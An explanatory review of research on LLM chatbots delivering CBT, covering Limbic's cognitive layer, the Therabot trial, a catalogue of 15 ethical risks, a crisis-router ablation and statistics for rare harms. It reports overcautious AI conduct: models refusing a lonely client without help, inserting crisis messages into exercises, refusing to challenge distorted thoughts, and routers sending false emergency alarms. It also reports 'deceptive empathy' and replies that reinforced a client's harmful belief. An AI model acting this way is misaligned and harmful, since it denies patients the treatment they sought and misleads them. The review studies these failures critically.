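The company Limbic makes a "cognitive layer", a set of machine-learning models that make clinical decisions and guide an LLM's replies. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a test of the layer with 227 people. Each person had a live session with a standalone LLM, the same LLM plus the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. The LLMs were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3.

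Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale without knowing who or what had conducted each session. The LLMs scored 43% higher on average with the layer than without it, and the layer helped all four models about equally. In direct comparisons, clinicians preferred the version with the layer 83% of the time.

Random assignment and blind rating make this good evidence that the layer improved the ratings. It is harder to tell which part of the layer did so, or whether a better prompt would have done the same. In its summary of the study, Limbic calls the comparison system a standalone LLM and does not give its prompt. In an earlier preprint, *The Limbic Layer*, the company compared its system with "a prompted LLM", which could mean an LLM given one sentence or a full page of CBT instructions.

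The prompt matters because the scale gives points for CBT procedures that a model may skip unless told to follow them. A 43% gain could mean 43 points against 30, and the three items on these procedures could account for the entire 13-point difference. Limbic reports that the layer also scored higher on empathy and avoidance of harm, which suggests that CBT technique doesn't fully explain the gain, although a halo effect could have raised those scores.

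The layer also outscored the human therapists. According to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*, six therapists took part, and each participant had a single session by text. With so few therapists working in an unusual format, the result is limited evidence about therapists in general. The participants' own ratings of the AI and the therapists did not differ significantly.

The randomised study compared sessions and did not measure symptoms weeks later, so Rollwage and colleagues also examined symptoms in 8,920 people who were already using Limbic's app, some of them alongside human therapy in England's health service. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure.

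Nobody assigned these people to more or less exposure to the layer. It becomes more active during structured therapy sessions, so its heaviest users are probably people who keep starting and finishing them. These users may be more motivated, less ill or better supported at home.

Such differences could produce the entire gap. Suppose motivated users recover 60% of the time and other users 25% of the time, whatever the app does. If 77% of the high-exposure group and 23% of the low-exposure group are motivated, their recovery rates will be 52% and 33%. The layer may well explain part of the gap, but the numbers alone can't show how much.

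An earlier trial of the company's app shows how such patterns can mislead. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomly assigned 540 adults to use either the app or PDF CBT workbooks for six weeks. People used the app far more than the workbooks, yet symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups. Within the app group, people who used the personalised features had larger reductions in anxiety. The randomised comparison is the better guide to whether the app reduced symptoms more than the workbooks did.

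Limbic could find out whether the layer improves recovery more than a carefully written CBT prompt by switching the layer off for a random half of consenting users and giving them the prompt instead. But it has a commercial interest in the layer doing better. Its researchers ran the Nature Medicine study, and Limbic describes itself as venture-funded. Blind rating protects against bias from clinicians who favor the product, but not against a developer who gives the baseline a weak prompt.

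### Counting harm separately

An average can improve while some people get much worse. Suppose 95 out of 100 users improve by 3 points on a depression scale and the other five worsen by 10. The average still improves by 2.35 points. A trial should therefore report how many people deteriorated in each group, along with suicidal crises, emergency care and replies that clinicians consider unsafe.

In the Therabot trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The corrections sound more alarming as a rate per user than as a rate per message. Users sent about 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction per 2,100 messages. That is also one for every eight users, although several may have involved the same person.

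These counts can't show whether Therabot made people safer or less safe. People with depression often have suicidal thoughts, and staff could see these in the Therabot group's messages but had no messages to read from the waiting-list group. A trial with two chatbots can monitor both groups in the same way. The counts also come from a trial in which people monitored the chatbot, and Dartmouth quotes the lead researcher as saying that no generative AI system is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

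### Fifteen risks that persisted across prompts

Researchers need to define harmful replies before they can count them. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues followed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months as they wrote and revised CBT prompts for models from GPT-3 to Claude 3. The counsellors tested the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which an LLM wrote replies to clients' messages from real transcripts.

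The researchers grouped the problems into 15 ethical risks under five themes: poor adaptation to the client's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and poor handling of safety and crises. The risks persisted across models and prompts.

Some failures are typical of too much structure, as when one LLM kept classifying quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. Others are typical of too much warmth. In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born and called herself a burden. The LLM told her that this was "quite a heavy burden" to bear. The three psychologists, who all had experience in CBT, thought the LLM had reinforced the belief instead of questioning it. A person-centred therapist might defend the first part of the reply as a reflection of her feelings, but would probably want to hear more from her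 before adding to the metaphor.

The study also includes an example of abandonment, in which a lonely client received almost exactly the refusal that plain GPT-4 gave in Sahab and colleagues' trial, with no crisis number. One psychologist pointed out that the client had been talking about rejection, and the LLM had rejected them again.

Iftikhar and colleagues provide good evidence that a CBT prompt doesn't eliminate these risks. But they don't report how often each one occurred under each prompt, and they tested only CBT prompts, so the study can't show whether structured prompts make harm more or less common than empathetic prompts do. The models they tested are also several generations old.

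Developers can still use the 15 risks as a checklist for both conditions, but they should count each risk separately because the risks differ in kind and seriousness. For example, the psychologists considered any "I understand" from an LLM deceptive, because an LLM has no self that could understand. Under that rule, almost every reply from an empathetic-prompt baseline would be a violation, and a total that combined those violations with missed suicide risks would be meaningless.

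### Removing a safety router

A structured system's safety advantage may come from software outside the prompt as well as from crisis instructions in it. *Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling* (2026) separately tested a component that retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and a risk router that checks each message for signs of crisis. If the router finds any, it bypasses the LLM and sends a prewritten message with emergency contacts.

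An LLM judge scored replies to 1,889 written scenarios from 0 to 5:

| Version | Empathy | Clinical fidelity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.59 | 4.14 | 4.61 |
| Without retrieval | 4.21 | 3.40 | 4.10 |
| Without risk routing | 4.38 | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| LLM alone | 4.09 | 3.10 | 3.25 |

The paper concludes that retrieval drives fidelity and routing drives safety. The largest drops fit that conclusion, but removing either component substantially lowered both scores. Removing the router lowered fidelity by 0.62 points, nearly as much as removing retrieval did (0.74), and removing retrieval lowered safety by 0.51.

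The 0.89 drop in average safety without the router is also surprisingly large for a component whose main job is to handle crises. Even if every crisis reply fell from 5 to 0, crises would have to make up 18% of all scenarios to cause that drop. That is possible, because suicidal thinking is one of the main topics in the Chinese half of the data. But the router also sorts the remaining messages into two types, so removing it may have changed ordinary replies too. Reporting safety scores separately for crisis and non-crisis scenarios would show which explanation is right.

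The last row doesn't complete a factorial design, because the LLM alone also lacks the full system's dialogue manager, which takes each conversation through set stages. A version with the dialogue manager but without retrieval or routing would show whether retrieval and routing interact.

In 43 scenarios, the system found no relevant guideline and replied only that it had "insufficient local data to formulate response". In ten others, the router wrongly flagged a crisis. In one of these, a client wrote about thinking a lot about death but added, "I don't want to die, and I'm not suicidal," and the system told the client to contact emergency services. The paper's list of failures has no category for missed crises, which are more dangerous than false alarms.

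False alarms are hard to avoid when real crises are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 conversations involve a serious risk of suicide, and a router catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It will raise 19 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about five alarms in six will be false. If the router ends every flagged conversation, many people who wanted to talk will get a phone number instead. A gentle question about suicidal thoughts would do them much less harm.

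Caution can also disrupt treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* describes models that inserted crisis resources into controlled exercises and refused to challenge distorted thoughts. Some also tried to calm patients during exposure to distressing memories. The paper classifies these as protocol violations. This doesn't show that patients got worse, but a judge who rewards every crisis message would miss the problem. Developers should report missed crises and false alarms separately for each condition.

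### What no harmful replies in 300 sessions means

Suppose a developer reviews 300 sessions and finds no harmful replies. The true rate could still be well above zero. If a proportion *p* of sessions contain a harmful reply, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

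(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a review of n sessions finds no harmful ones, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harmful sessions is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 sessions, the limit is 1%. If the true rate were 1%, about one in 20 such reviews would find no harmful sessions. A service that runs 10,000 sessions a month could therefore have up to 100 harmful sessions a month even if the review found none.

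The same rule applies to published results. The system with the risk router made no unintended diagnoses in 1,895 scenarios, so the upper limit on the rate in similar scenarios is about 0.16%. Kuta reported no adverse events among the 104 people assigned to a chatbot, but that would allow a rate of up to 2.9% even if all of them had used it and reported back.

The upper limit is higher if reviewers miss some harmful replies. If they notice only 60% of them, the limit for 300 clean sessions is 1.7%. The limit is also higher if the sessions resemble each other. Suppose the 300 sessions come from 30 simulated clients with ten sessions each, and the occurrence of harm correlates at 0.3 between sessions with the same client. The effective number of sessions is then 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81, and the upper limit is 3.7%.

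Comparing two systems takes far more data. If the baseline produces harmful replies in three of 300 sessions and the structured system in none, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25 by Fisher's exact test). A developer would need about 4,700 sessions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%.

Testing the situations in which harm is most likely requires fewer sessions. Suppose 3% of clients mention suicidal thoughts, and a system mishandles 10% of those conversations. The developer would expect about one such failure in 300 ordinary sessions, but about 30 in 300 sessions with simulated clients who all mention suicidal thoughts. Thirty failures would be enough to put the failure rate between roughly 7% and 14%. Multiplying by 3% gives an overall rate of 0.2% to 0.4% for this one kind of harm, provided the simulated clients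 reveal their thoughts as real people do. Many real people would begin with something less direct, such as "I'm a burden on other people", so the test should include clients who never use the word "suicide".
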